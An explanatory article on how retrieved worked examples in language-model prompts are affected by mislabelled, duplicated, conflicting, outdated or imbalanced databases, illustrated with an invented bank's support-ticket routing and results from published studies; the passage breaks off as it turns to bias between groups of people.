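# Retrieved worked examples in language model prompts: the risks of redundant, conflicting and biased databases

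## How retrieved examples work and what can be wrong with them

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to pick up a task from a few solved cases in its prompt. If a prompt contains three customer messages, each followed by the name of the department that handled it, and then a fourth message with no department, the model will usually supply one. This doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so it requires no retraining, and the effect ends with the prompt. Each solved case is called an *example*, or demonstration, and consists of an input and its answer, sometimes with the reasoning between them.

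Early systems used the same examples for every input. A developer wrote them by hand or drew them at random from labelled data. Many systems now keep a database of solved cases and search it for each new input, so that the prompt includes the cases most like the new one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 22 papers on this approach in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, Schoch and Ji (2025) surveyed which properties of the examples help a model, which harm it, and where the results disagree. Both surveys are relevant here because any flaw in the database can end up in the prompt.

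### From stored ticket to answer

Suppose a bank has kept 1,000 past support tickets, each labelled with the team that received it: Cards, Transfers, Accounts, Loans or one of a few smaller teams. A language model has to route the new tickets. The bank is invented, but its ticket collection closely resembles BANKING77, a real dataset of 13,083 short bank queries under 77 labels, some of which partly overlap. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset for research on customer service.

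The system begins by turning each stored ticket into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. A smaller model, the encoder, does this once for the whole database. When a new ticket comes in, the encoder turns that into a vector too, and a program called the retriever scores every stored ticket against it. The usual score is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q, x_i) = \frac{v_q \cdot v_i}{\|v_q\|\,\|v_i\|}$$

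Here $v_q$ is the vector of the new ticket $q$ and $v_i$ is the vector of the stored ticket $x_i$. The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The denominator divides this sum by the vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the score. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

The retriever then keeps the *k* stored tickets with the highest scores. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, give the general form, in which $D$ is the database, $y_i$ the answer stored with $x_i$, and $s$ any score of similarity:

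$$C_q = \text{TopK}_{(x_i,\, y_i) \in D}\; s(q, x_i)$$

The bank uses k = 4. For the new ticket "My new card still hasn't come, where is it?", the retriever might return these:

| Retrieved ticket | Team |
|---|---|
| "Ordered a card ten days ago, nothing yet" | Cards |
| "When will my replacement card get here?" | Cards |
| "Can you track the card you posted to me?" | Cards |
| "The letter with my PIN never arrived" | Cards |

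The program writes the four tickets into the prompt, each followed by its team, and then the new ticket followed by a blank. The model fills in the blank, and the program reads the team from the model's answer.

The score does not depend on $y_i$. The retriever compares the new ticket only with the text of the old ones, so an old ticket that went to the wrong team ranks as high as it would have if it had gone to the right one.

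A retrieved document supplies facts that the answer needs, such as the bank's current fees, whereas a retrieved example only shows how someone answered a similar case. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) makes the same distinction for accident reports. Its system retrieves other reports that people have annotated, not outside evidence about the accident in question.

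### Why people retrieve examples

Results with a fixed set of examples depend heavily on which examples are in it. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 five different random sets of examples for the same task, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Accuracy was between 93.9% and 95.8% with four of the sets and 86.9% with the other. They then tested GPT-3 on 100 factual questions, using as examples either the ten stored questions closest to each one or the ten farthest from it. GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the close examples and 31% with the far ones.

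On film reviews, retrieving examples with a general-purpose encoder raised GPT-3's accuracy to 91.99%, from an average of 87.95% with random examples. Liu and colleagues also tested retrieval without GPT-3, by taking a vote among the labels of the retrieved examples. The vote was right 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. With an encoder trained on sentiment data, the vote reached 92.46% and GPT-3 reached 93.43%. Presumably the general-purpose encoder had matched reviews by subject rather than by verdict. An encoder can therefore retrieve examples that are similar in ways that may not determine the answer.

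GPT-3 is an old model, but retrieved examples have also beaten random ones in more recent work. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, they did better at almost every number of examples, and by more when there were several classes to choose from. The gap narrowed from about 32 examples upward. Retrieval therefore has the most to offer in a case like a bank with many teams and four examples per prompt.

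Retrieving similar examples does not always help. Luo and colleagues report that random examples did consistently better than retrieved ones on commonsense reasoning in several studies. Even where similarity helps, it is a proxy for usefulness. Song and colleagues took the 20 closest candidates for each query and had a second model re-rank them by how likely each was to help. With eight examples per prompt, this raised average accuracy over five classification datasets by 3.34 and 4.45 percentage points for two small language models, compared with using the closest eight.

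### Six defects, on the bank's tickets

The simplest defect is a *wrong label*, where the answer stored with a case is incorrect. Ticket 212 reads "How long until my new card arrives?" but is labelled Loans because a clerk clicked the wrong line. It will be retrieved often, since many customers ask about card delivery. Models tend to repeat the answer attached to a close match (the copying effect), so the new ticket can end up with the same wrong label. Such errors are not rare in real data. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) ran two automatic checks on the dataset's 10,003 training queries and flagged more than 1,400, about 14%, as possibly mislabelled. One flagged query is about how many days a new card takes to process, but it is labelled as a problem with contactless payment.

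Correct tickets can still waste space in the prompt if they repeat each other. In ticket 338, a customer writes "App won't let me log in", and the same customer repeats the complaint in tickets 339 and 340 within the hour. These tickets are *near-duplicates*, stored cases so alike that the second adds almost no information to the first. The retriever scores each ticket without regard to what it has already selected, so when the next customer reports a login problem, three of the four examples in the prompt are nearly identical. Luo and colleagues describe this redundancy as the known weakness of taking the top k.

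An *example conflict* occurs when two tickets in the same prompt imply different answers for the same kind of case. For example, ticket 415, "Why hasn't my transfer gone through?", went to Transfers, but ticket 671, "Why is my transfer still pending?", went to Accounts. Both queries come from BANKING77, where Ying and Thomas found them under different labels. They flagged 590 queries in total because a very similar query (cosine similarity above 0.85) had another label.

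Examples can conflict even when no one has made a mistake. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023) describes a customer who asks, in one sentence, to close a savings account and move the remaining money to a checking account. Two labels fit this request, so two careful clerks could send two such tickets to different teams.

A database can also have a *skewed share*, meaning that one kind of case or one answer fills far more of it than the others do. Say 610 of the bank's tickets went to Cards and 12 to Loans, one of which was ticket 529, "Can I pay off my car loan early?" When a customer asks about paying off a loan with a credit card, the retriever finds ticket 529 and three tickets about card payments. The prompt then shows Cards three times and Loans once, which makes the model more likely to choose Cards (majority-label bias). Real support traffic is skewed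 too. *Intent Induction from Conversations for Task-Oriented Dialogue Track at DSTC 11* (2023) reports a highly skewed mix of requests in support conversations from insurance, banking and finance. The bank dialogues in *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* include 243 requests to check a balance and three about credit scores. So a database that accurately reflects the bank's traffic can still be skewed.

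Coverage is the extent to which a database contains every kind of case the system will meet. A *missing kind of case* is one whose share of the database is zero. The bank has a bereavement team, but families have always reached it by phone, so none of the 1,000 tickets concerns the account of someone who has died. When the first such message arrives in writing, the retriever still returns four tickets, because top-k has no minimum score. The closest is ticket 903, "Please close my savings account", which went to Accounts, and nothing in the prompt marks it as a poor match. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* raises the similar concern that retrieved accident reports may resemble the new report but lack the categories it needs.

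The last problem is an *outdated rule*. Ticket 57, from 2024, reads "I don't recognise a payment on my card" and went to Cards, which was correct at the time. In March 2026 the bank opened a Disputes team for exactly these complaints. A reviewer who checked ticket 57 against the 2024 rules would still pass it. Luo and colleagues point out that much of the research assumes a database that never changes, while in practice the inputs shift over time. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists outdated retrieved documents among the causes of contradictions within a prompt. Outdated tickets cause them too, because ticket 57 will contradict the first tickets from Disputes once they enter the database.

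### Conflict with other examples and conflict with the model

The word "conflict" covers two situations that call for different treatment. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024), a survey, separates contradictions between pieces of the prompt ("inter-context") from contradictions between the prompt and what the model absorbed in training ("context-memory"). "Memory" there means the model's own knowledge, not a store of past cases such as an AI agent keeps. (The survey's remaining type, in which a model answers the same question differently when the wording changes, can occur with no examples in the prompt.)

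Tickets 415 and 671 contradict each other, so an instruction to follow the examples is not well defined. A different conflict would arise if this bank sent every forgotten PIN to its fraud team. The stored tickets would all agree, but a model trained on a lot of text about banks might well choose Cards. The examples would be right in that case, and the bank would want the model to follow them.

It takes some care to study conflicts among examples separately from conflicts between examples and the model's prior knowledge. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) does this by corrupting a single example in tasks where models do no better than chance without examples, such as working out a hidden arithmetic operation or the meaning of made-up words. The models therefore could not use prior knowledge to resolve the conflict. Ticket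 routing is less clear-cut, because the model has a good idea of what a card is but doesn't know how this bank divides its work.

### The no-example baseline

Suppose the bank repairs all six defects. The examples may still do harm. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, separate the correctness of an example from its usefulness, which they define as the change in error when the example is removed:

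$$\Delta R(D, i) = R(D \setminus i) - R(D)$$

$D$ is now the set of examples in the prompt, $R(D)$ the model's error rate with all of them, and $R(D \setminus i)$ its error rate without example $i$. A positive value of $R(D \setminus i) - R(D)$ means that the example helps. Even a correct example can have a negative value. In their sentiment test, Qiu and colleagues replaced ordinary examples with ones built on negation, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", with the label negative. All the labels were correct. With all 32 examples replaced, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, though that of the largest recent models hardly changed.

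The natural yardstick for a whole set of examples is the *no-example baseline*: the same model and the same question, with no examples in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues report it for hard logic puzzles, next to the accuracy with eight unaltered examples. Five of their eight models show the range:

| Model | No examples (%) | Eight correct examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 |
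| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 |

The two losses are small, and all eight models gained on medium-difficulty puzzles. Still, the older models gained a lot from the examples, while two of the newer ones gained nothing.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found the same pattern on school and competition mathematics, using examples retrieved by various methods. The stronger open models of the time did about as well with eight retrieved solutions as with none, or worse, while older and weaker models such as Llama-2-7B clearly benefited. They also found that common scoring scripts marked some correct answers wrong. The scripts took the last number in the output as the answer, but without examples the models often put their answer in a marked box, as the prompt had asked.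 After this was fixed, the no-example score on the easier of the two test sets rose above all the others, because most of the examples' apparent benefit had come from their effect on how the models formatted their answers.

These results may not hold for the bank. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic from public text, but not that this bank sends forgotten PINs to its fraud team. Examples are therefore more useful there, but so is a sentence in the instructions that states the rule, which needs no retriever. Schoch and Ji note that published results conflict on whether a few examples work better than none, with the answer varying by dataset and model.

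So the bank has to route the same held-back tickets with four retrieved examples and with none, and compare the results. If the examples do not improve the routing, the bank should leave them out, because they lengthen every prompt and someone has to maintain 1,000 old tickets.

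## Checking the labels in the database

If the bank keeps its examples, it has to decide how much work to put into checking their labels. Checking may matter more when examples are retrieved than when they are drawn at random. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reported the well-known finding that accuracy barely fell when the labels of randomly drawn examples were replaced with random ones. Later that year, *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) reported that random labels did serious damage when the examples were retrieved.

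### Why random labels looked harmless

Min and colleagues tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt had 16 examples drawn at random from the training data. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

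If there are two possible labels, about half of the random labels will be right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. With these prompts, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

Their explanation was that the examples mostly show the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout of an answer. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences did lower the scores of several models, by between 3 and 16 points. A model trained on many reviews can already distinguish good ones from bad ones, so the examples only need to indicate that this is the task. An example with the wrong label does that nearly as well as one with the right label.

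### The copying effect

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-J on three sets of customer reviews. Correct and random labels again gave similar accuracy when the examples were chosen at random, but random labels gave much lower accuracy than correct ones when the examples were the nearest reviews.

They then put an example in the prompt whose text was identical to the review in question, and counted how often the model gave the label attached to it:

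| Label on the identical example | GPT-J gave the same label (%) | GPT-NeoX gave the same label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| Wrong | 73.9 | 81.7 |

The reviews in this test were either positive or negative, so a model that followed a wrong label got the answer wrong. With 16 random, correctly labelled examples, GPT-J classified about 84% of these reviews correctly. One wrong label on an example that exactly matched the review was enough to make it misclassify most of them.

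Lyu and colleagues introduced the term *copying effect* for this behaviour. They point to earlier research on attention heads, the parts of a model that relate one piece of text to another. Some of these heads find an earlier passage like the current one and repeat whatever came after it. In a prompt made of examples, a label comes after each input, so these heads may copy the label of a similar example.

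This explains both results. A random set of 16 reviews rarely includes one that closely resembles the new review, so the model has little to copy and answers from what it learned in training. But a retriever selects the most similar reviews, whose labels the model is most likely to repeat.

Close matches with random labels can make a model less accurate than it is with no examples. In another test, Lyu and colleagues took sentences from a large body of unlabelled text and attached random labels to them. On product reviews, GPT-J was right 73.2% of the time with no examples, 77.8% with random sentences and 62.1% with the closest ones. They raised accuracy to 80.1% by using the sentence next to each close match and replacing the labels with synonyms ("good" where the answer should be "great"), which gave the model less to copy. This method suits people who have no labels, but the bank has them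 and wants the model to copy them whenever they are right.

These models are long out of date, but recent work shows the same pattern. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B sort political texts into categories from researchers' codebooks. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, retrieved examples raised Mistral's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.55 to 0.77. The paper also tested a plain vote among the labels of the retrieved examples, with no language model involved. On the two tasks where retrieval helped substantially, the vote recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement. When the labels were changed but the retrieved texts stayed the same, the models' answers changed with the labels.

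GPT-3 behaved very differently on film reviews, where the vote was no better than chance and the model evidently relied on its own knowledge. The bank's routing rules are more like a codebook than a film review. In tasks of this kind, most of the benefit comes from the labels, and wrong labels can remove it.

### How many prompts contain a wrong label

Suppose that a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, that errors fall independently of each other, and that each prompt contains $k$ examples. The probability that a prompt contains at least one wrong label is

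$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With 10% of labels wrong and four examples, this is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The table adds BANKING77's rate of suspected errors (14%) and a very noisy database (30%):

| Wrong labels in the database | At least one in the prompt | At least two | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 14% | 45% | 10% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 76% | 35% | 0.8% |

When 90% of a database's labels are correct, a third of the prompts built from it contain a wrong label. Most of those prompts also contain three correct labels, which limits the harm.

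It is optimistic, though, to assume that errors are independent. Errors in real databases cluster because they come from clerks who misunderstood a rule. Suppose 100 of the bank's 1,000 tickets have wrong labels, all on one subject, because the clerk who handled that subject always chose the wrong team. If new tickets resemble old ones, one customer in ten will get a prompt in which all four examples name the same wrong team, and the rest will be unaffected. If the errors were independent, all four examples would be wrong for only one customer in 10,000.

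Prompts in which every example has the same label are especially risky. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six open models with up to 8 billion parameters, on tasks as simple as telling descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. Random labels did little harm, as in the 2022 experiments. But when all eight examples were labelled "cat", none of the models got more than 12% of the dog descriptions right. The largest model got 0%, compared with 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog". These were base models, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. A Llama model with that training did much better in its normal chat format, although a gap of 18 points remained. These results are still a good reason to look for clusters of errors before scattered ones.

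Independence also fails when someone deliberately plants misleading examples in a database, so it matters who can add cases to it. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) found that retrieval cut the success rate of attacks on the new case by 4.87% but raised the success rate of attacks on the examples by 2%.

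### What a noisy database costs current models

The most direct current evidence comes from *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, November 2026), a study by a single unaffiliated author. It concerns typed decision models, which take a text, a closed list of options and an instruction, and return a probability for each option. They are built for jobs like ticket routing. The main model was TypeSafe's Jev 1.13.

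The study used 12 datasets. Eight are public, including BANKING77. Language models wrote the other four for the study, so that no model could have seen them in training. Every comparison is paired, meaning the model receives the same items with and without one change. Bodner fixed the items, tests and decision rules before each of the ten runs. For most tasks, the retriever finds the 20 stored texts closest to the new one, and the prompt shows at most three of them per label.

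Wrong labels can lead a model to the wrong answer, as one BANKING77 question about topping up an account shows. With no examples, Jev wrongly chose "top-up failed" with a probability of 68%. With three correctly labelled examples, it chose the right answer at 99%. Bodner then gave the same three texts wrong labels, and Jev wrongly chose "pending top-up" at 82%. This question is not typical, because only 55 of the 800 requests followed this pattern, and a fixed rule picked it from those 55. Across all 800, wrong labels turned 277 answers from right to wrong and only nine from wrong to right.

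In a real database, the closest matches will seldom all have wrong labels, so Bodner also tested whole databases with a known share of wrong labels. Some wrong labels came at random from all the other classes. Others, called *confusable wrong labels*, came from the three classes most similar to the right one. The test covered customer requests, legal clauses and the choice of software tools.

With a clean database, retrieved examples raised Jev's accuracy by 7.7 points over the no-example baseline. When 30% of the labels were wrong, random errors lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and errors between easily confused labels lowered it by 7.0. The remaining gain in the second case was 0.7 points, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to +2.9, so the test no longer showed that the examples helped.

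With 10% confusable labels, the loss was 1.8 points, and the examples still beat the baseline by 8.1. At 50%, the loss was 10.2 points with random errors and 19.3 with confusable ones. (Bodner ran these two levels without the legal clauses, which is why 8.1 can exceed the 7.7 for a clean database.) The loss therefore grew faster than the share of wrong labels, presumably because the correct examples in a prompt can outweigh an occasional wrong one but not many.

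The damage was also greatest on the items where the bank would most want help. A noisy database caused a loss of 15.5 points on items where Jev's top probability without examples was between 0.5 and 0.8, compared with 5.3 points on items where that probability was higher.

With 30% confusable labels, six decision models from other vendors lost more than Jev did, with an average loss of 12.6 points and a range of 4.4 to 29.0. Four of the six ended up 7.5 to 27.9 points below their own no-example baselines. A general chat model from OpenAI lost 11.7 points on the one dataset Bodner gave it. Familiarity with public test data doesn't explain the result, because on the four private datasets Jev lost 7.8 points and the other six models lost 14.1 on average.

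The results call for caution, partly because one person planned and approved everything, AI agents ran the analyses, and each run was designed in light of the one before. The tests also differed from the bank's setup. Most of the databases had equal numbers of cases per class, and the prompts held many more than four examples. It isn't obvious whether using fewer examples makes the bank more or less vulnerable, because one wrong label in four is a larger share of the evidence, but a longer list has more chances to include one. The size of the bank's loss could be quite different, but it is much safer to predict that accuracy would fall, since it fell for all the models tested.

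Confusable labels deserve the most attention because they are the errors that people make. A clerk is unlikely to send a question about a late transfer to the bereavement team, but may well send it to Accounts. Confusable errors also tend to favour the same few neighbouring classes, so several of them in one prompt can support the same wrong answer. (Bodner's experiments on that effect within single prompts belong with contradictory examples, in a later section.)

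When the model has to write an answer instead of choosing a label, the order is reversed, and absurd errors do more harm than plausible ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, tested Llama-2-7B on six datasets, with some of the stored answers replaced either by answers from a different task or by plausible but false ones that ChatGPT had written. One dataset asks for database queries in response to questions about geography. These are the scores as the share of wrong answers rises:

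| Examples and type of error | Clean | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples, unrelated errors | 28.0 | 23.2 | 17.4 | 14.1 |
| Closest examples, unrelated errors | 44.2 | 27.3 | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Closest examples, plausible errors | 44.2 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 34.9 |

A plausible but incorrect query still shows the model what a query looks like, which an answer from another task does not. In a classification prompt, every label comes from the same list, so incorrect labels all show the format equally well and differ only in how plausible they are.

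The first two rows also show that the closest examples beat random ones by 16 points when the answers were clean. This advantage disappeared at 40% unrelated errors, and random examples did better at 60%. With noisy answers, eight examples generally did worse than two. Gao and colleagues also ran a classification test on an older model, GPT-Neo, and found the pattern Lyu and colleagues had described, in which wrong labels hardly mattered with random examples but did considerable harm with the closest ones.

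### Checking by hand

Someone can read the tickets and correct the labels. Bodner simulated a partial audit, in which a checker corrects 10% of a noisy database. Checking a random 10% recovered 0.7 points, and checking the 10% that the retriever returned most often recovered 1.0, but the test did not show that this was really better than choosing at random.

These small gains are about what one should expect. A random tenth of the database contains about a tenth of its errors, and 0.7 points is a tenth of the 7.0 points lost to those errors. Nothing suggests that a small audit can recover more than a small share of that loss. The bank may be able to afford a complete audit, since a clerk who knows the current rules could read all 1,000 tickets in about 17 hours at one minute each.

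In a larger database, comparing each case with its neighbours takes little compute and helps choose which cases to read. Ticket 212, the question about a new card that a clerk sent to Loans, is surrounded by similar tickets labelled Cards, so a program can flag it without calling a language model. If most of the errors in BANKING77 are among the queries that Ying and Thomas flagged, checking those queries, a seventh of the data, would remove most of the errors, while checking a random seventh would remove only about a seventh of them. The comparison will miss errors where a clerk mislabelled a whole subject, because the neighbouring tickets have the same wrong label. Sampling a few tickets from each clerk and each subject helps find those errors.

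If the checker can't tell what a ticket's correct label is, the ticket should be removed from the database. In Bodner's single-prompt tests, deleting correct examples lowered performance by 13.1 points less than giving them wrong labels did.

### Cleaning by program

Bodner also tried using the model to clean the database, but accuracy did not improve. Jev labeled every stored case without examples, and Bodner dropped the cases where its answer disagreed with the stored label. On 20 of the BANKING77 classes, with 30% of labels wrong, accuracy was 80.2% before cleaning and 80.0% after. On financial tweets, it was 74.1% before and 73.5% after.

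The likely reason is that Jev, on its own, got only about 70% of those banking questions right. Out of every 100 stored cases, 70 had correct labels, and Jev would have given roughly 21 of those a different label. So the program threw out many good examples along with the bad. The good examples it threw out were cases Jev got wrong on its own, and correct examples of such cases are the most useful in the database.

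Kang, Son and colleagues (2024) reported a worse failure of the same idea in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*. They trained a small classifier on a verified 10% of the data and dropped retrieved examples whose labels were unlikely according to the classifier. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, this filtering lowered GPT-Neo's accuracy from 70.3% to 44.6% even when every label in the database was correct. They attributed the drop to the imperfect classifier.

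Their own method corrects labels instead of deleting examples. They trained GPT-2, a small older language model, on the verified 10% to take all ten retrieved examples together and output a corrected list of labels. The corrected examples then go into the main model's prompt. On detecting hate speech in tweets, with half of the stored labels wrong, this raised GPT-Neo's accuracy from 50.3% to 64.0%, close to the 65.7% it reached with clean labels.

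The correction also made the results more consistent. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the tweets rose from 63.7% to 70.2%, and its standard deviation over ten random placements of the errors fell from 1.01 to 0.65 points, with both figures averaged across error rates. When labels are noisy, accuracy depends partly on which examples happen to be mislabelled, and correction reduces that dependence.

The method is less convincing at the error rates that a bank is likely to have. When 10% of the labels were wrong to begin with, correction raised the share of correct tweet labels from 90% to 95.1%, but left the sentence pairs about the same, at 90.3%, and lowered the film reviews, which were rated on a five-step scale, to 67.3%. GPT-Neo's accuracy on the film reviews still rose from 33.6% to 36.8%, perhaps because many of the new errors were only one step off. A bank's departments have no such scale,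 so a wrong label there can't be close to the right one in this way.

The method of Gao and colleagues needs no verified data. It relies on *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. For a text $z$ made of the tokens (word pieces) $z_1, \dots, z_n$,

$$\text{Perplexity}(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If a stored question has a wrong answer, the two together tend to be more improbable. The difference is small, however, and it is easily lost among differences in difficulty, since a hard question with the right answer can be more improbable than an easy question with the wrong one.

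Gao and colleagues therefore compare each example only with similar ones. For each example the retriever selects, the program finds its four nearest neighbours in the database and ranks all five by perplexity. If the selected example falls in the less probable half, the program replaces it with its nearest neighbour from the other half. The program would probably replace ticket 212, because "Loans" is a surprising label for a question about a card and most of the ticket's neighbours are labelled "Cards".

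These are the scores of Llama-2-7B with the closest examples, before and after replacement:

| Dataset | Clean | 20% plausible errors | 20% unrelated errors | 60% unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 68.6 → 70.1 | 64.7 → 67.8 | 59.6 → 66.7 | 29.3 → 48.1 |
| Geography queries | 44.2 → 43.3 | 41.3 → 42.6 | 27.3 → 42.3 | 10.0 → 24.4 |
| Shell commands | 35.7 → 33.9 | 32.6 → 31.3 | 27.4 → 32.5 | 10.0 → 23.5 |

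The method recovers a great deal of the lost performance when the errors are absurd. With plausible errors at 20%, the gains are small, and scores fall on shell commands. When the database is clean, scores fell on four of the six datasets, by up to 1.8 points. This makes sense because the program replaces examples even when nothing is wrong with them, and the replacement is usually a slightly worse match.

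The method assumes that most of the neighbours have correct answers and that the model is able to notice a bad one. Gao and colleagues tested both assumptions. With 90% unrelated errors, the improvement shrank to about one point. With 60% unrelated errors, the method improved a 6.7-billion-parameter model by 5.2 points but a 1.3-billion-parameter model by only 0.5.

The method can also fail when a bank has unusual rules, such as sending forgotten PINs to the fraud team. If one such ticket went to Cards by mistake, it would have the label that the model predicts and so the lowest perplexity in its group, and the program could replace a correct example with the wrong one. Any method that judges labels by the model's own predictions has this problem. It removes errors that the model would probably not have made by itself, and it is least reliable on local rules, which are the main reason for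 having the database.

One way around this is to judge examples by their effect on answers. *DemoShapley* (2024) scores each stored example by how much it contributes to accuracy, so mislabelled ones should score low. In a test with 100 examples per dataset, 10% of them deliberately mislabelled, it found the errors in toxicity data better than the other methods did, with both GPT-J and ChatGPT-3.5. But a low score doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because correct examples can also lower accuracy, as Qiu and colleagues showed. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) leaves wrong labels in place and adjusts how sharply the model concentrates its attention on particular parts of the prompt, using mislabelled examples as a test. This requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model usually won't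 have.

For the bank, then, programs are better at listing suspicious tickets than at deleting or rewriting them. If a listed ticket turns out to be correct, a clerk has lost a minute checking it, whereas an automatic deletion may remove the bank's only good example of an unusual rule.

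## Checking which cases the database over-represents or lacks

Even if every case in a database is labelled correctly, the database can be a poor sample of the cases the model has to handle. The bank's 1,000 tickets include 610 for Cards, 12 for Loans and none for the bereavement team, and correcting the labels barely changes those numbers.

### How a common class reaches the answer

When a database is skewed toward one class, cases of that class fill most of the prompt, and majority-label bias then makes the model more likely to choose that class.

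When examples are chosen at random, the calculation used for wrong labels also gives the probability that a rare class will be missing from the prompt. This is $(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is now the class's share of the database and $k$ is the number of examples in the prompt. A class with 5% of the cases will be missing from 66% of prompts with eight examples (0.95⁸). Loans, with 1.2% of the cases, will be missing from 95% of prompts with four examples.

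Similarity search improves these odds, because a question about a loan usually resembles other loan tickets more than it resembles card tickets. Suppose that a case of the rare class is $r$ times as likely as any other case to be close enough for retrieval. The rare class then makes up this share of the retrieved examples:

$$s = \frac{rp}{rp + (1-p)}$$

The table applies this to a class with 5% of the cases and treats the eight examples as independent draws from the close cases:

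| $r$ | Expected share of the prompt | Chance that none of the eight belongs to the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 5% | 66% |
| 2 | 10% | 45% |
| 10 | 34% | 3% |
| 19 | 50% | 0.4% |

So a fairly good retriever will nearly always find a case of the rare class, but the prompt will often hold more cases from other classes. The rare class makes up half the examples in the prompt only when $r$ reaches 19, or 82 for Loans.

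The value of $r$ varies from ticket to ticket. It is high for a message about mortgage rates, which shares few words with card tickets, but low for a question about paying off a loan with a credit card, where a loan example would help most. It can also be low for a whole task if the encoder matches cases on something unrelated to the label, as the general-purpose encoder apparently did with film reviews. If a class has only two stored cases, the prompt can include at most those two, whichever retriever is used.

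Adding more examples can make this worse for rare cases. Nejjar, Ahmed and Fink (2024), in *IM-Context*, studied small transformers that predict numbers, such as a person's age from a photograph. They considered a model that does no better than averaging the labels of the $k$ nearest cases, and split its expected error into three parts:

$$\left(y - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \sigma^2$$

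Here $y$ is the true value, the $y_i$ are the neighbours' labels and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels. Adding neighbours always shrinks the middle term. For a common value this is the main effect, since the extra neighbours have similar labels. For a rare value, the database soon has no more similar cases, so the extra neighbours come from the common range and move the average away from $y$. On two datasets, this error bound for rare values first fell and then rose as $k$ grew. The bank would have the same problem with 20 examples per prompt, because at least eight of them would have to come from categories other than Loans.

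Once the common label dominates the prompt, the model starts to favour it. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes this majority-label bias as a shift in how likely each label is before the model considers the particular case. In that study, Llama-3.1-8B accepted or rejected answers about videos, and the experimenters varied only the balance of Yes and No among its examples. The bias changed the share of answers that the model accepted, but a surplus of Yes and an equal surplus of No did not have equal and opposite effects.

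Imbalance may do less harm in a prompt than in training data. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) compared prompting with ordinary training on the same imbalanced data. The trained models lost up to 15% of their performance as the imbalance grew, and in-context learning did better than training at medium and high imbalance with all three language models. The paper also concluded that the number of examples per class does not affect in-context learning. That broader claim is harder to believe, because it seems to conflict with the judge experiment and with the prompts whose eight "cat" labels made models call nearly every dog a cat.

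Leaning toward the common class is sometimes reasonable. If 61% of live tickets belong to Cards, an ambiguous ticket probably does too. The lean does harm when the database's class shares differ from those of live traffic, or when a mistake on a rare case is much more serious than one on a common case.

### Skew between groups of people

If a database records more bad outcomes for one group of people than another, the model may carry that difference over to new cases. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medical images, asking GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a skin lesion was malignant or a chest X-ray showed a collapsed lung.

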